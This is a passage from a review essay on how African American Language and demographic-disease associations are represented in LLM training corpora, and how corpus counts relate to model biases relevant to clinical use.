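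Weighted by the size of the bands, about 42% of these documents contain AAL features. If that held for everything the classifier labelled AAL, the share in C4 would fall from 0.07% to about 0.03%. But the five bands contain only about 60,000 of the 280,604 C4 documents labelled AAL. The other four fifths must have had probabilities below 0.5, and the annotators' sample included none of them. They may contain AAL more often than the rest, if the trend in the table continues, or the classifier's labels for them may be no better than chance.

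The annotators also saw only documents that the classifier had picked out, so we can't tell from their work how many it missed. A long news story with two paragraphs of quoted AAL would count as White-aligned English. If one in a thousand of the remaining documents in C4 contained some AAL, there would be about 365,000 of them, more than the published count. The published shares could therefore be too high or too low by a factor of two or more. Even with those extra documents, AAL would appear in fewer than two documents in a thousand. We can conclude that AAL is rare in these corpora, but the shares are too uncertain to conclude that it is, for example, one and a half times as common in Dolma as in the Pile.

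### Documents are not speakers

*Data Caricatures* concludes that AAL is underrepresented relative to the American population. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* puts the number of speakers at more than 30 million, or roughly 9% of Americans. That percentage is about a hundred times AAL's share of documents in the Pile, but the comparison is not fair. Speakers of AAL, like speakers of most dialects, write much of what they publish in standard English. A large part of the web is not in anyone's everyday speech, and the biggest single source in C4 is Google's patent site. The corpora also include pages from all over the world. Finally, documents range in length from tweets to books, and models learn from tokens, so even a correct share of documents would not give AAL's share of the training tokens.

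For a clinic, it would be more useful to compare the kind of language in the corpus with the kind its patients use. The absolute amount of AAL may matter too. The classifier labelled 3.1 million documents in Dolma as AAL, and if 42% of them contain it, that is still 1.3 million documents. Counting documents can't show whether a model needs a certain amount of a dialect or a certain proportion of it.

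### Lyrics, advertisements and stereotypes

The AAL that C4 does contain may be a poor guide to how people talk. About 12% of the documents labelled AAL share a run of at least eight tokens with a hip hop lyric, and nearly 15% do without the block list. The team considers these figures lower bounds, because a changed spelling or a song missing from the lyrics collection would hide a match. But the figures could also be too high, because eight tokens may be only six or seven words, and a long document could match a line from one of many songs by accident.

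Annotators judged 51% of the C4 documents in which they found AAL features unlikely to be written by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by a human. Others were posts by companies imitating AAL to sell things, such as an invitation to "ball out" by clicking a link. If the unchecked documents resemble the checked ones, combining this figure with the 42% above suggests that only about one in 6,000 C4 documents is written in AAL by someone who speaks it.

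The annotators also rated 24.5% of the AAL texts in C4 as reinforcing stereotypes and 28.9% as inappropriate for a model to produce. These figures deserve less trust because the annotators agreed so little on them. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored −0.02 for stereotypes and 0.19 for appropriateness, compared with 0.75 for whether a text had AAL features at all. The first two scores also rest on only about 14 shared texts. The team deliberately left both terms undefined because it wanted personal reactions. A text that is unsuitable for a chatbot to produce can still be useful for it to learn from. For example, a model that scores patients' speech needs to have seen swearing in AAL as well as in standard English, because patients swear.

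### What the filters remove

Dodge and colleagues compared C4's text from before and after its makers applied a block list of obscene words. The list removed 42% of the documents labelled AAL, 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, and 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English. The counts in *Data Caricatures* imply a 37% loss for AAL, but this is not independent confirmation because both teams used the same classifier on the same corpus. A good part of the loss may be rap lyrics, which contain many of the listed words.

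To estimate how the block list changed the grammar, *Data Caricatures* used a different tool to search the documents for 17 constructions, including "ain't", "finna" for something about to happen, and inverted negatives like "ain't nobody". All 17 were less common after the block list was applied. The largest drop was in sentences that leave out "is" or "are", which had been the most frequent feature and became much rarer. The filtered text would therefore give a model fewer examples of AAL features, in different proportions. Some of the removed sentences will also have been song lyrics, which use the same grammar.

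The block list still accounts for little of the overall shortage. Without it, AAL's share of C4 would be 0.11% instead of 0.07%. Stricter selection can reduce AAL's share much more. In FineWeb-Edu, which developers selected from FineWeb for educational value, the share is about a thirtieth of FineWeb's already small one.

Newer corpora rely on trained filters rather than word lists. The team tested 16 of them, including filters for English, toxic language and general quality, on RedPajama-v2 documents that the dialect classifier had labelled AAL or White-aligned English. Thirteen of the 16 were more likely to remove the AAL documents. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their model of good text, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains hardly any AAL.

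This test has a serious weakness, because many of its "AAL" documents may not be in AAL. The team took only documents with a classifier probability of at least 0.8, but in C4 fewer than a third of such documents had any AAL features. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, many of the "AAL" documents were lists of artists and search terms, which a good filter ought to remove. In a further test with better material, 11 of the 16 filters favoured transcripts of real AAL conversations over both tweets and song lyrics, but that test had no matching conversations in standard English. Running the filters on the same texts in both dialects would settle whether they treat the dialects differently, and several collections of such pairs now exist. The team plausibly suggests that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters, because transcripts of ordinary AAL conversation are hardly ever online.

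### The same problem in two dialects

In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) gave models the same content in AAL and in standard English and measured the differences at each stage from tokenization to answer. The main material was about 1,200 problems in logic, mathematics, planning and programming that AAL speakers had rewritten in their dialect.

Eight models answered the problems, both with and without writing out their reasoning. They ranged from open-weight models with 8 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which newer models have since replaced. Accuracy was lower on the AAL version in all 16 combinations of model and method, by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points (3.4 on average). GPT-5.5 got 91.1% right in standard English and 88.0% in AAL when it wrote out its reasoning.

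The number of tokens a dialect needs is evidently a poor guide to how well a model predicts it. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may keep "building" whole but break "buildin'" into three pieces. On paired tweets, AAL needed about 0.07 more tokens per word than standard English. In another set of texts, which a program had converted by rule into five varieties of English, the Indian and Singaporean versions needed fewer tokens than the standard ones. Yet these two were the hardest of the five for models to predict, with median perplexity four to five times that of the standard text, compared with about three times for AAL.

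Elle then made nine smaller models process the problems one character at a time, so that both dialects were split the same way. If tokenization caused the accuracy gap, this should have closed it. The gap narrowed in four models and widened in five, with no significant change overall.

The models also remained less sure what would come next in AAL. The study measured this by entropy,

H = −Σ p(w) ln p(w)

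where the sum runs over every possible next token w. Entropy is zero if the model is certain and 0.69 if it is divided equally between two tokens. Averaged over a problem, it was higher for the AAL version in 93.0% of pairs, whether the model received ordinary tokens or single characters. The paper contradicts itself on whether the switch made the entropy gap smaller, but it clearly did not remove it.

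This shows that how text is split when a model answers is not the main cause of the accuracy gap. Tokenization during training could still contribute, because the models learned AAL from text split by their usual tokenizers, and switching to characters afterwards cannot undo any harm from that. Testing this would require training a model with a different tokenizer from the start.

### What the weights can and cannot reveal about the training text

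The measurements include nine base models, which have had no post-training. All nine predicted AAL less well than standard English, and their log perplexity was 0.56 higher on average. That corresponds to a perplexity about 1.75 times as high, a large difference for any clinical score that treats high perplexity as a sign of illness. Because the gap appears in base models, post-training cannot be the only source of the models' difficulty with AAL.

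Elle's boldest claim is that the same content in another dialect is harder for models to learn from than entirely different content in standard English. The paper bases this on gradients, the lists of adjustments to a model's weights that would make it predict a given text better. Training applies such adjustments repeatedly. If only content mattered, the AAL and standard English versions of a problem should produce similar gradients. On a scale where 1 means identical in direction, the similarity between the two versions averaged 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated problems in standard English.

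The measurements don't quite support that. A model learns to predict every word of a text, so its gradient reflects wording at least as much as meaning. The unrelated problems came from the same few test collections and often shared phrases and layout, which would make their gradients similar. Texts with 15% of their characters missing scored 0.36, almost the same as AAL. An unusual gradient may only mean that the model still has something to learn. The models were also fully trained, so the result describes what a little more training would do, not what happened during pretraining. Pythia's and OLMo's checkpoints would allow the same measurement at many points in training.

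Unfamiliar wording does not fully explain the accuracy gap either. Text with missing characters was harder for the models to predict than AAL, but no kind of typing noise, including this one, lowered accuracy by more than 1.23 points, compared with 3.09 for AAL in the same models. The models may react to AAL in some more specific way, or the rewriting may have made a few problems slightly more ambiguous, which random typing errors would not do. Elle checked that paired texts had the same meaning for the tweets and the rule-converted sentences, but not for the problems that produced the accuracy figures.

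None of the models in the study has a public training corpus. Llama, Gemma and Qwen have open weights, and the GPT models are closed. So the study can attribute part of the difficulty to the weights, but it cannot connect it with the amount of AAL in the training text. The evidence fits the title's claim that dialect biases persist "throughout the language modeling pipeline", but not the paper's stronger claim that they accumulate at every step, because Elle trained no models and acknowledges that the experiments cannot identify when the disparities arose. Repeating the measurements on Pythia and OLMo, whose corpora now have AAL counts, would be a first step, but those corpora differ in so many other ways that a match between AAL's share and a model's results would be weak evidence.

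### Reward models

Developers often use a reward model to build an assistant. This is a separate model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Its scores guide the assistant's post-training. If the reward model handles AAL badly, the assistant may acquire the same fault even if its pretraining corpus was perfectly balanced.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 questions, each with a better and a worse answer. They used rules to convert the questions and answers into AAL and checked whether the models still picked the better answer. All 17 picked it less often in AAL, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was significant for 12. In one example, the question was a request for help with blood test results and was the same in both dialects. The model picked the answer that recommended seeing a professional when the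 answers were in standard English, but the one that offered to interpret the results when they were in AAL.

All 17 models also gave lower scores to answers in AAL than to the same answers in standard English. This result depends heavily on the rule-based conversion. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts by human writers, six models preferred standard English, nine preferred AAL, and two showed no significant preference. Those texts are also imperfect, because most were tweets with no question before them. But the contrast suggests that the models were partly penalising awkward English, since AAL speakers had rated the naturalness of one stage of the conversion at only 3 out of 5.

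Elle found similarly mixed results in ten reward models. Five gave significantly higher scores when the question was in standard English, three when it was in AAL, and two showed no significant difference. Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that reward models are less reliable on AAL, but poor evidence that they consistently score it lower.

Mire and colleagues suggest that the loss of accuracy may come partly from a scarcity of AAL in human preference data. They measured that scarcity with the same tweet-based classifier, so the exact amounts are doubtful. If their explanation is right, an auditor would need the post-training data as well as the pretraining corpus to find the cause.

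### Does more dialect text help?

If a shortage of AAL causes the errors, adding AAL should reduce them. The clearest support comes from speech recognition. *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (2024) describes how an earlier team used a dialect classifier to find AAL in a large collection of recordings, transcribed it automatically and trained a recogniser on the result. This reduced the difference in error rates between dialects by 38.5%. The paper also describes a study in which a recogniser trained only on AAL did better than one trained on both AAL and standard English. These results may not apply to written language, because a recogniser has to learn how a dialect sounds.

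There is less evidence for text models. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) further pretrained three open-weight models on about 20 million tokens of speech and writing in 18 national varieties of English, such as Indian, Nigerian and Jamaican English. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions. In one test, the models did language tasks in standard English and in a version converted to AAL by rules. The table shows how many points lower the models scored on the AAL version.

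| Model | At the start | After further pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 12.3 | 8.8 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.0 | 8.3 | 7.1 |

The gap shrank each time. Further pretraining narrowed it by lowering all three models' scores, by between 4 and 11 points on the AAL version and by more on the standard one. After fine-tuning, only Qwen did clearly better on AAL than at the start, and Gemma was still 9 points below its original score. The added text was not AAL, so the experiment is better evidence about variety in general than about AAL. It also shows the danger of judging a repair by the gap alone, since a developer can close a gap by making a model worse for everyone.

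A model may improve on a dialect without added dialect text. In *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, Srivastava and Chiang (2026) trained an older Llama model further on German, Italian and Arabic web text, without selecting any dialect text, and tested it on dialects of these languages, such as South Tyrolean German. Some copies of the model received the text unchanged, and others received it with artificial changes such as random spelling errors. Results on the dialects improved by 3.0 points on average, with gains of about 2.8 points from the unchanged text and about 4.3 from text with random spelling errors. The web text will have contained a little dialect by chance, and this Llama model probably knew much less German than English, so the same training might help less with AAL. Still, an improvement after adding AAL would not prove that AAL had been missing. The experiment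 suggested for Pythia, with one copy trained further on AAL and another on standard English, would need a third copy trained on misspelled standard English.

A test on AAL itself found that more AAL helped only modestly. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested six open-weight models on 17,479 AAL tweets and their standard English translations. Even after an opening in AAL, all six models predicted the standard continuation more easily. This result overstates the problem because another language model, Gemini, wrote the standard versions, and language models tend to predict each other's prose easily. The models also classified each tweet as positive, negative or neutral. In the pairs where translation error was least likely to interfere, the classification changed with the dialect for between 13% and 48% of tweets, depending on the model. Changes at these rates are worrying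 for any tool that looks for low mood in people's writing.

After the team fine-tuned the models on continuations that matched the dialect of the opening, the models chose the AAL continuation for an AAL opening 6 to 12 percentage points more often. Another method worked better and involved no training. From 7,000 pairs of tweets, the team calculated the average difference between a model's internal states for AAL and for standard English, then added a multiple of it to four layers while the model was running. The models then chose the AAL continuation 18 to 24 points more often, and their sentiment labels became more consistent, though still far from fully consistent. This method required the model's weights and the paired tweets, but no training corpus. The team has not tried it on clinical judgements, where pushing a model towards AAL might have side effects.

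### Other varieties and populations

Counts for other groups are rougher. Dodge and colleagues put Hispanic-aligned English at 0.09% of the documents in C4. That figure comes from the same classifier that proved unreliable for AAL, and it needs the same check by people who speak the variety. The annotators of the AAL documents found that the classifier had mistaken several other kinds of English for AAL, including a passage in Hawaiian Creole. One of the published examples of a rap lyric appears to be in Nigerian Pidgin. The AAL count therefore includes text in these varieties, and a model may confuse them similarly.

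Dodge and colleagues also looked up where a sample of 175,000 pages in C4 was hosted. Just over half were in the United States. For every 10,000 American pages there were 340 from India, 10 from the Philippines, 6 from Pakistan and 3 from Nigeria, although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers. The sample therefore had fewer than 30 Nigerian pages. Many Nigerian sites probably run on servers abroad, so the true share must be higher. Even so, a medical chatbot trained on C4 and used in Lagos would have learned its English mostly from text written elsewhere.

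For gay and lesbian patients, the corpora lose relevant subject matter rather than dialect. Among the identities Dodge and colleagues searched for, the block list was most likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientations. They read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% and 36%, respectively, were neither offensive nor sexual. In a larger sample of all the removed documents, only 31% were mainly sexual, and the rest included groups of documents about medicine and health.

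The same study contains an early attempt to match a model's bias with its corpus. Dodge and colleagues put 294,000 questions to a model pretrained on C4, which had to choose between people of two ethnicities in each. "Jewish" was among the ethnicities it linked most with good qualities, and "Arab" among those it linked most with bad ones. They then counted emotionally loaded words in the paragraphs of C4 that mentioned either group. Of these words, 73.2% were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7% near "Arab". The difference was smaller in articles from the *New York Times* and absent in those from Al Jazeera. The counts match the direction of the model's answers, but Dodge and colleagues say that they have not shown a causal link. They also compared only two groups, chosen from among the most extreme, so the match could be due to chance.

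## Comparing disease mentions in the Pile with model rankings and real prevalence

A model may link a disease with one group of people because its training text mentions the two together. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) counted such mentions for 89 diseases in the Pile, the corpus used to train the Pythia models, and compared the counts with the associations of models trained on the same text. The models are now old, but nobody appears to have made a larger comparison of this kind in medicine. The counts predicted the models' racial associations poorly, partly because of how the team compared them.

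### Three rankings for each disease

For each disease, Chen and colleagues ranked six racial and ethnic groups: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Indigenous and Pacific Islander. They ranked men, women and non-binary people separately.

The corpus ranking uses co-occurrence counts. Two doctors drew up lists of terms for the diseases and groups, and a program counted how often a disease term and a group term appeared in the same stretch of 250 tokens, about the length of a long paragraph. The top-ranked group was the same with stretches of 50 or 100 tokens.

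The model ranking uses ten sentence templates, such as "[disease] is more common in [group] patients". The team filled in every disease and group, recorded each model's logits (raw scores that the model converts into probabilities) and averaged them over the ten templates. The group with the highest average ranked first.

The prevalence ranking uses American health statistics. Medical students searched for rates by race and sex, but the figures they found came from different years, and some covered a single hospital while others covered the whole country. Only 15 of the 89 diseases had usable data, which came from a national survey. Even some of these figures are doubtful. The rate for "perforated ulcer" would mean that nearly 6% of White Americans have a hole in the stomach or gut, so it presumably covers ulcers of every kind. The rate of chronic kidney disease among Indigenous people is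 given as zero, probably because there was no estimate, which puts them last in the ranking.

### Kendall's tau

The team compared rankings with a statistic called Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of groups and checks whether the two rankings put them in the same order. With n groups, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings score about 0. The published prevalence figures leave out Pacific Islanders, one of the six racial groups, so the remaining five form ten pairs. The table shows the rankings for bronchitis, with the model ranking taken from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

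| Group | Mentions in the Pile | Corpus rank | Llama 3 rank | US rate per 10,000 | Prevalence rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7,092 | 1 | 3 | 330 | 2 |
| Black | 4,475 | 2 | 2 | 370 | 1 |
| Hispanic | 879 | 3 | 5 | 230 | 4 |
| Asian | 857 | 4 | 1 | 210 | 5 |
| Indigenous | 806 | 5 | 4 | 290 | 3 |

The corpus and prevalence rankings disagree about the order of three pairs (White and Black, Hispanic and Indigenous, and Asian and Indigenous) and agree about the other seven, so tau is (7 − 3)/10, or 0.4. A random order of the five groups would score 0.4 or higher about 24% of the time (29 of the 120 possible orders). We can therefore learn little from a single disease, and the team averaged tau over diseases.

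### Results for Pythia and Mamba

The fairest test used Pythia and Mamba, a family of models with a different internal design, because their developers trained both on the Pile alone. One of the Mamba models tested may be an exception, since "slimpj" in its name suggests that it was trained on another corpus, SlimPajama. If corpus counts determine a model's associations, the associations of models trained only on the Pile should have followed the Pile's counts.

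White people were the most mentioned racial group in the Pile for 87 of the 89 diseases. The models usually ranked either White or Black people first, but their top group often differed from the Pile's, and Chen and colleagues call the agreement "generally poor". Pacific Islanders came last in both the Pile and the models' rankings. Indigenous people were second from last in the Pile for 86 diseases, while the models ranked Hispanic people second from last for almost every disease.

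Men were the most mentioned gender for 59 diseases. Larger models' gender rankings generally matched the corpus less closely than those of smaller models. Agreement with the corpus was no better for diseases mentioned often in the Pile, so a shortage of text about rare diseases does not explain the mismatch. The correlation between model rankings and real prevalence was near zero at every model size. The rankings were usually closer to the corpus than to real prevalence, especially for gender, which suggests that the corpus had some influence.

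These results are hard to reconcile with the claim, in the paper's list of contributions, that differences in the training data "align with these logits, irrespective of model size and architecture". That claim suggests that an auditor can work out a model's associations by counting words in its corpus. For race, the detailed results support only the much weaker claim that White and Black people rank high in both the corpus and the models and that Pacific Islanders rank last.

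### Why the counts and scores are hard to compare

The program counted the word "white" even when it did not refer to people, so a passage about an infection and a patient's white blood cells counted as a mention of White people near that infection. The same problem affects "black", as in a description of black stools. The team tried software that identifies what a word refers to, but it was too slow for a corpus of this size. They did not estimate how many counts are wrong, so it is unclear how much of White people's lead in mentions is real.

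Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, built a system for web text that first detects references to demographic groups and then classifies the attitude towards them. The detection step might filter out many uses of "white" that refer to blood cells rather than people.

The comparison with prevalence has a more basic flaw, because it sets a corpus ranking based on totals against a prevalence ranking based on rates. Indigenous people are a small part of the American population, so even an accurate corpus would probably mention them alongside most diseases less often than it mentions White people. In the published figures, they have the highest rate for 10 of the 15 diseases but rank last of the five groups in the Pile for 14.

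This flaw largely explains why the corpus appears unrelated to real prevalence. The average tau between the two, calculated from the published counts and rates, is about −0.05, but it rises to about 0.37 when Indigenous people are excluded. With all groups included, a model that copied the Pile's ranking exactly would have scored near zero against real prevalence, as Pythia and Mamba did.

Ranks also hide how much a group's share of mentions varies between diseases. Indigenous people account for 6.7% of the mentions of the five groups near mental illness but only 2.1% near coronary artery disease. That threefold difference might affect a model, but it changes their rank only from fourth to fifth.

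The model scores have a similar fault. Both sizes of Llama 3 ranked Asian people first for all 89 diseases with English templates, and Black people first for all 89 with French templates. With Chinese templates, the chat version of Llama 2 ranked non-binary people first for 88 diseases, while the version without post-training ranked men first for 88. Since the same group can rank first for diseases as different as arthritis and Covid-19, the scores probably depend more on how likely the group's name is to appear in that kind of sentence than on the disease.

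A model's ranking of the sexes can correlate positively with real prevalence without reflecting any knowledge of disease. With only two sexes to compare, tau for a single disease is either 1 or −1. Men have the higher rate for 9 of the 15 diseases and women for 6, so a model that always ranks men first will average (9 − 6)/15, or 0.2. The Mistral model without post-training ranked men first for all 89 diseases in French, and its published score was exactly 0.20.

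It would be better to check whether a group's count or model score for a disease is above that group's usual level. *Cross-Care* mostly compared raw ranks, so the poor agreement it found between Pile counts and model rankings is weak evidence against the idea that training text shapes medical associations.

### Tests on newer corpora

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole disease comparison with a newer corpus and the models trained on it. Researchers have studied the same question for other kinds of bias, using better measures.

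Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which corrects for how common each word is:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v)) ]

Here P(u, v) is the probability of finding the words u and v near each other, and P(u) and P(v) are their separate probabilities. PMI is 0 if the words appear together as often as expected by chance and 1 if they do so twice as often. A group that a corpus rarely mentions can therefore have a high PMI with a disease.

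The team took pairs of sentences that differ in one stereotyped term, such as "lazy" or "diligent" in a sentence about Italy. They calculated which term had the higher pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the group in a sample of the model's own training corpus, and checked which sentence the model assigned the higher probability. For the 1-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 and Pythia, the association in the corpus and the model's preference were positively correlated after correction for word frequency and sentence length. The correlation was absent at the start of training and significant from step 2,000, which for Pythia is about 1.4% of the way through. It was largely unchanged after OLMo 2's post-training.

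Yahia and colleagues also used the Pile for Pythia, and they found a correlation, though not proof of cause, where *Cross-Care* had found poor agreement. Their better measure is a likely reason for the difference, but they also tested everyday stereotypes instead of diseases.

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, compared the text a model writes with its training data. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled up to 100,000 documents from Dolma and counted male and female words in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words. The base OLMo 7B model followed these proportions closely but exaggerated them. On a scale from 0 (an even split between men and women) to 0.5 (every mention is of one sex), the average occupation scored 0.25 in the corpus and 0.35 in the model's text.

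The assistant version, OLMo-7B-Instruct, wrote about women more than men in most occupations, so an auditor who had examined only Dolma would have predicted the opposite. Some of the difference from the base model may come from the prompts, because the team gave the base model unfinished sentences but asked the assistants questions. Post-training is also a plausible cause, because Thaler and colleagues found that the sexes were more balanced in the post-training data than in Dolma.

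This matters for the fictional multiple sclerosis patients that Ahsan and colleagues studied, because OLMo-7B-Instruct also generated them. Post-training may have added to the excess of women among these patients, but it cannot have simply added women for every disease, because most of the colon cancer patients OLMo invented were men.

In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) tested a version of BERT further trained on notes from a Boston hospital. Soetan took 98 sentences from those notes, inserted descriptions such as "Black female", and measured the probability the model assigned to words such as "refused". Of 32 significant differences between groups, 21 ran in the opposite direction to the word frequencies in the notes. For example, "refused" was twice as frequent in notes about Black patients as in notes about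 White patients, but the model assigned it a lower probability for a Black woman than for a White man. Soetan concludes that the bias is mostly "model-generated rather than data-inherited", which would make corpus audits look almost pointless.

The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. The published word rates for Hispanic patients are all multiples of about 4.17, and those for Asian patients are all multiples of about 4.76, which suggests that many of them are based on only one, two or three uses of a word. The paper's tables also list only 17 of the 32 significant results. ClinicalBERT was built on BERT, which had been trained on books and Wikipedia articles, so an association missing from the hospital notes could have come from those texts. Soetan also grouped the notes by the race in each patient's record, but the model could learn only from the text of the notes. Ahsan and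 Wallace found that such notes seldom mention race.

### GPT-4 and a stand-in corpus

Auditors who want to explain a closed model's behaviour cannot count its training corpus, but they can use a proxy, an open corpus that might resemble it. Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) tried this for GPT-4 in *Seeds of Stereotypes*, which shares some researchers with *Cross-Care*. Their proxy was the original RedPajama, a 1.2-trillion-token corpus built to imitate the training data of Meta's first Llama model. They counted mentions of the 18 diseases for which Zack and colleagues had asked GPT-4 to invent patients, and looked for demographic terms within a window of 100 words.

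Only 8.23% of the disease mentions had a racial term nearby, compared with 43.27% for gender. Among the racial terms, 45.70% were terms for Black people and 37.66% were terms for White people, although Black people make up about 12% of Americans and White people about 58%. Hansen and colleagues suggest that writers often mention race only when a patient is not White, and that "black" may often refer to a colour.

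Black terms were therefore about 1.2 times as common as White ones. In the Pile, they were only about 0.6 times as common over the 15 diseases with published counts. The counts differ on which group appears more often near diseases, even though both corpora are mostly English and contain web pages, books, Wikipedia and scientific papers. The difference may come from the methods rather than the text, since the studies used different diseases, term lists and windows. Hansen's list includes lupus and sarcoidosis, which writers may discuss especially often in connection with Black patients. Until someone applies one method to both corpora, neither count is a safe guide to a third corpus that nobody outside the company can see.

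In some cases, RedPajama and the patients GPT-4 invented overrepresented the same group relative to real cases. Asian people were slightly overrepresented in the corpus near mentions of hepatitis B and greatly overrepresented among GPT-4's patients with the disease. The same was true of Black people and hypertension. In other cases the two differed. Hispanic people were underrepresented near mentions of tuberculosis in RedPajama but overrepresented among GPT-4's tuberculosis patients. Hansen and colleagues describe their results as mixed.

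Even the matches are weak evidence that similar text caused GPT-4's bias. Black Americans have a higher rate of hypertension than White Americans (3,220 versus 2,390 per 10,000 in *Cross-Care*'s figures). GPT-4 could have learned this from an accurate medical article and then exaggerated it by describing a typical patient every time. The mismatch for tuberculosis is just as hard to interpret. GPT-4's corpus may differ from RedPajama, post-training may have changed the association, or the model may have linked Hispanic people with tuberculosis through a third subject that the counts do not include, such as poverty.

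Thaler and colleagues write that comparable biases "can reasonably be expected" in closed corpora. That is plausible for broad patterns, such as the shortage of women in text about engineering, but developers disclose too little for anyone to check. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a paper on security research, includes a list of disclosures in which the entry for GPT-4 mentions only "licensed, created, and publicly-available data sources", with no breakdown. The licensed text could include medical books and journals that an open corpus lacks. Meta made Llama 2's weights public but did not say how much text came from each source.

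Outsiders can test whether a model recognises a particular text. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, ran this test on paragraphs from 34 copyrighted books, including parts behind a paywall. On the paywalled parts, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini scored 0.54 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The two models may not have been trained on those pages, or the training may have left no detectable trace. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) describes another method, which looks for memorised passages using only a model's answers. It probably works only on large, capable assistants. Memorised passages are not a random sample of a corpus, so an auditor could not use them to estimate how often a disease is mentioned near a demographic group.

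Researchers who have a model's weights can choose a stand-in for its training data more systematically. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) selects documents from a large public collection until a model trained on them performs nearly as well as the original. The method approximates fine-tuning data, not a whole pretraining corpus. Two sets of text can also produce equally capable models but differ in their content about a small group of patients. Researchers cannot use the method on a closed model such as GPT-4, because its weights are not public.

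Researchers could test proxy corpora directly on a model whose training corpus is open, such as OLMo. They could compare OLMo's disease associations with PMI values from Dolma, its training corpus, and from the Pile. If the Pile predicted the associations almost as well as Dolma did, that would be a good reason to trust proxies for similar models. Nobody appears to have tried this for medical associations.

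### From small open models to the models that clinics use

*Cross-Care* gives little support for skipping the proxy corpus and assuming that a bias traced in Pythia or OLMo exists in a clinic's closed model for the same reason. With English templates, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 ranked Asian people first for 86 diseases, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 ranked Black people first for 70 and White people first for 19. If these rankings do not carry over from one open-weight model to another, auditors have no reason to expect them in a closed one. Chen and colleagues could not test closed models because most companies do not provide the scores that their method needs.

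Models trained on identical text can still differ in their biases. Yahia and colleagues compared ten copies of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Overall scores on one stereotype test varied by 3.94 percentage points, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44. That category has just 72 sentence pairs, so a 19.44-point difference is 14 pairs. Medical audits often rely on similarly small sets of cases, and an auditor who found a bias in one open model would need to check that it also appeared in copies trained with different random numbers.

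Model size is another obstacle, because *Cross-Care*'s gender results suggest that agreement with the corpus weakens as models grow. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* found that two related items had to appear together far less often in the training data for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo to represent their relation in a simple, linear form than for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo to do so. The paper compared only three models, so the pattern is uncertain. If it holds, a leading closed model might learn an association from a few documents that would not affect a small open model.

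A closed product may also add hidden instructions, filters or web search to its model. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out that these can all change an answer, and that outsiders cannot separate their effects from the model's own. They accept closed models for existence proofs, which show that a system can behave in a certain way. To explain the behaviour, a researcher needs at least the weights, and often the training data too.

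Broad tendencies seem more likely than particular associations to carry over from one model to another. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) compares 28,800 mental-health questionnaire answers simulated by four models with a national American health survey. None of the models produced a realistic population. Demographic characteristics accounted for 70.3% of the variation in average scores, and the choice of model for only 1.5%. A person's group therefore strongly influenced the answers from all four models, but the effects of particular characteristics differed between models. An auditor could expect a fifth model to be sensitive to race or sex, but should not assume that it would rate the same groups as more depressed.

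Auditors can still use open models to decide what to look for. Suppose Dolma and OLMo both link hepatitis B with Asian people more strongly than real rates warrant. An auditor could then run a counterfactual test on a clinic's closed model, using ambiguous liver cases that differ only in the patient's race. If the closed model suggested hepatitis B more often for Asian patients than the difference in real rates justifies, the open model would have helped uncover a disparity, although the cause of the disparity would remain unknown.

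## Tracing medical statements back to training documents

A program did all the counting in *Cross-Care*, so the counts did not separate White patients from white blood cells. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *How does my language model understand clinical text?*, had GPT-4o read samples of the documents they counted to find out how models learn medical shorthand from web text and whether models also learn false medical claims there. They did not compare groups of patients, but an auditor could trace a biased statement in a similar way.

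The study, which first circulated as *Diagnosing our datasets*, pairs OLMo 7B Instruct with Dolma and Google's Flan T5 with C4. It also pairs four sizes of Meta's first Llama model, and Alpaca, an assistant built on the smallest of them, with the original RedPajama. These last pairings are less exact than the paper suggests, because RedPajama is an imitation of Llama's training data and not the data itself.

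### From an abbreviation to a model's answer

In a hospital note, "AVSS" means "afebrile, vital signs stable". To find out how many documents could have taught a model this, Jia and colleagues used a search tool called WIMBD (short for "What's In My Big Data?") to count the documents that contain both the abbreviation and the full phrase. Some abbreviations have several meanings ("CA" can be cancer or California), so GPT-4o read up to 500 of the matching documents and judged whether each used the clinical meaning. The estimate is then

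estimated documents = (relevant documents in sample / documents in sample) × all matching documents

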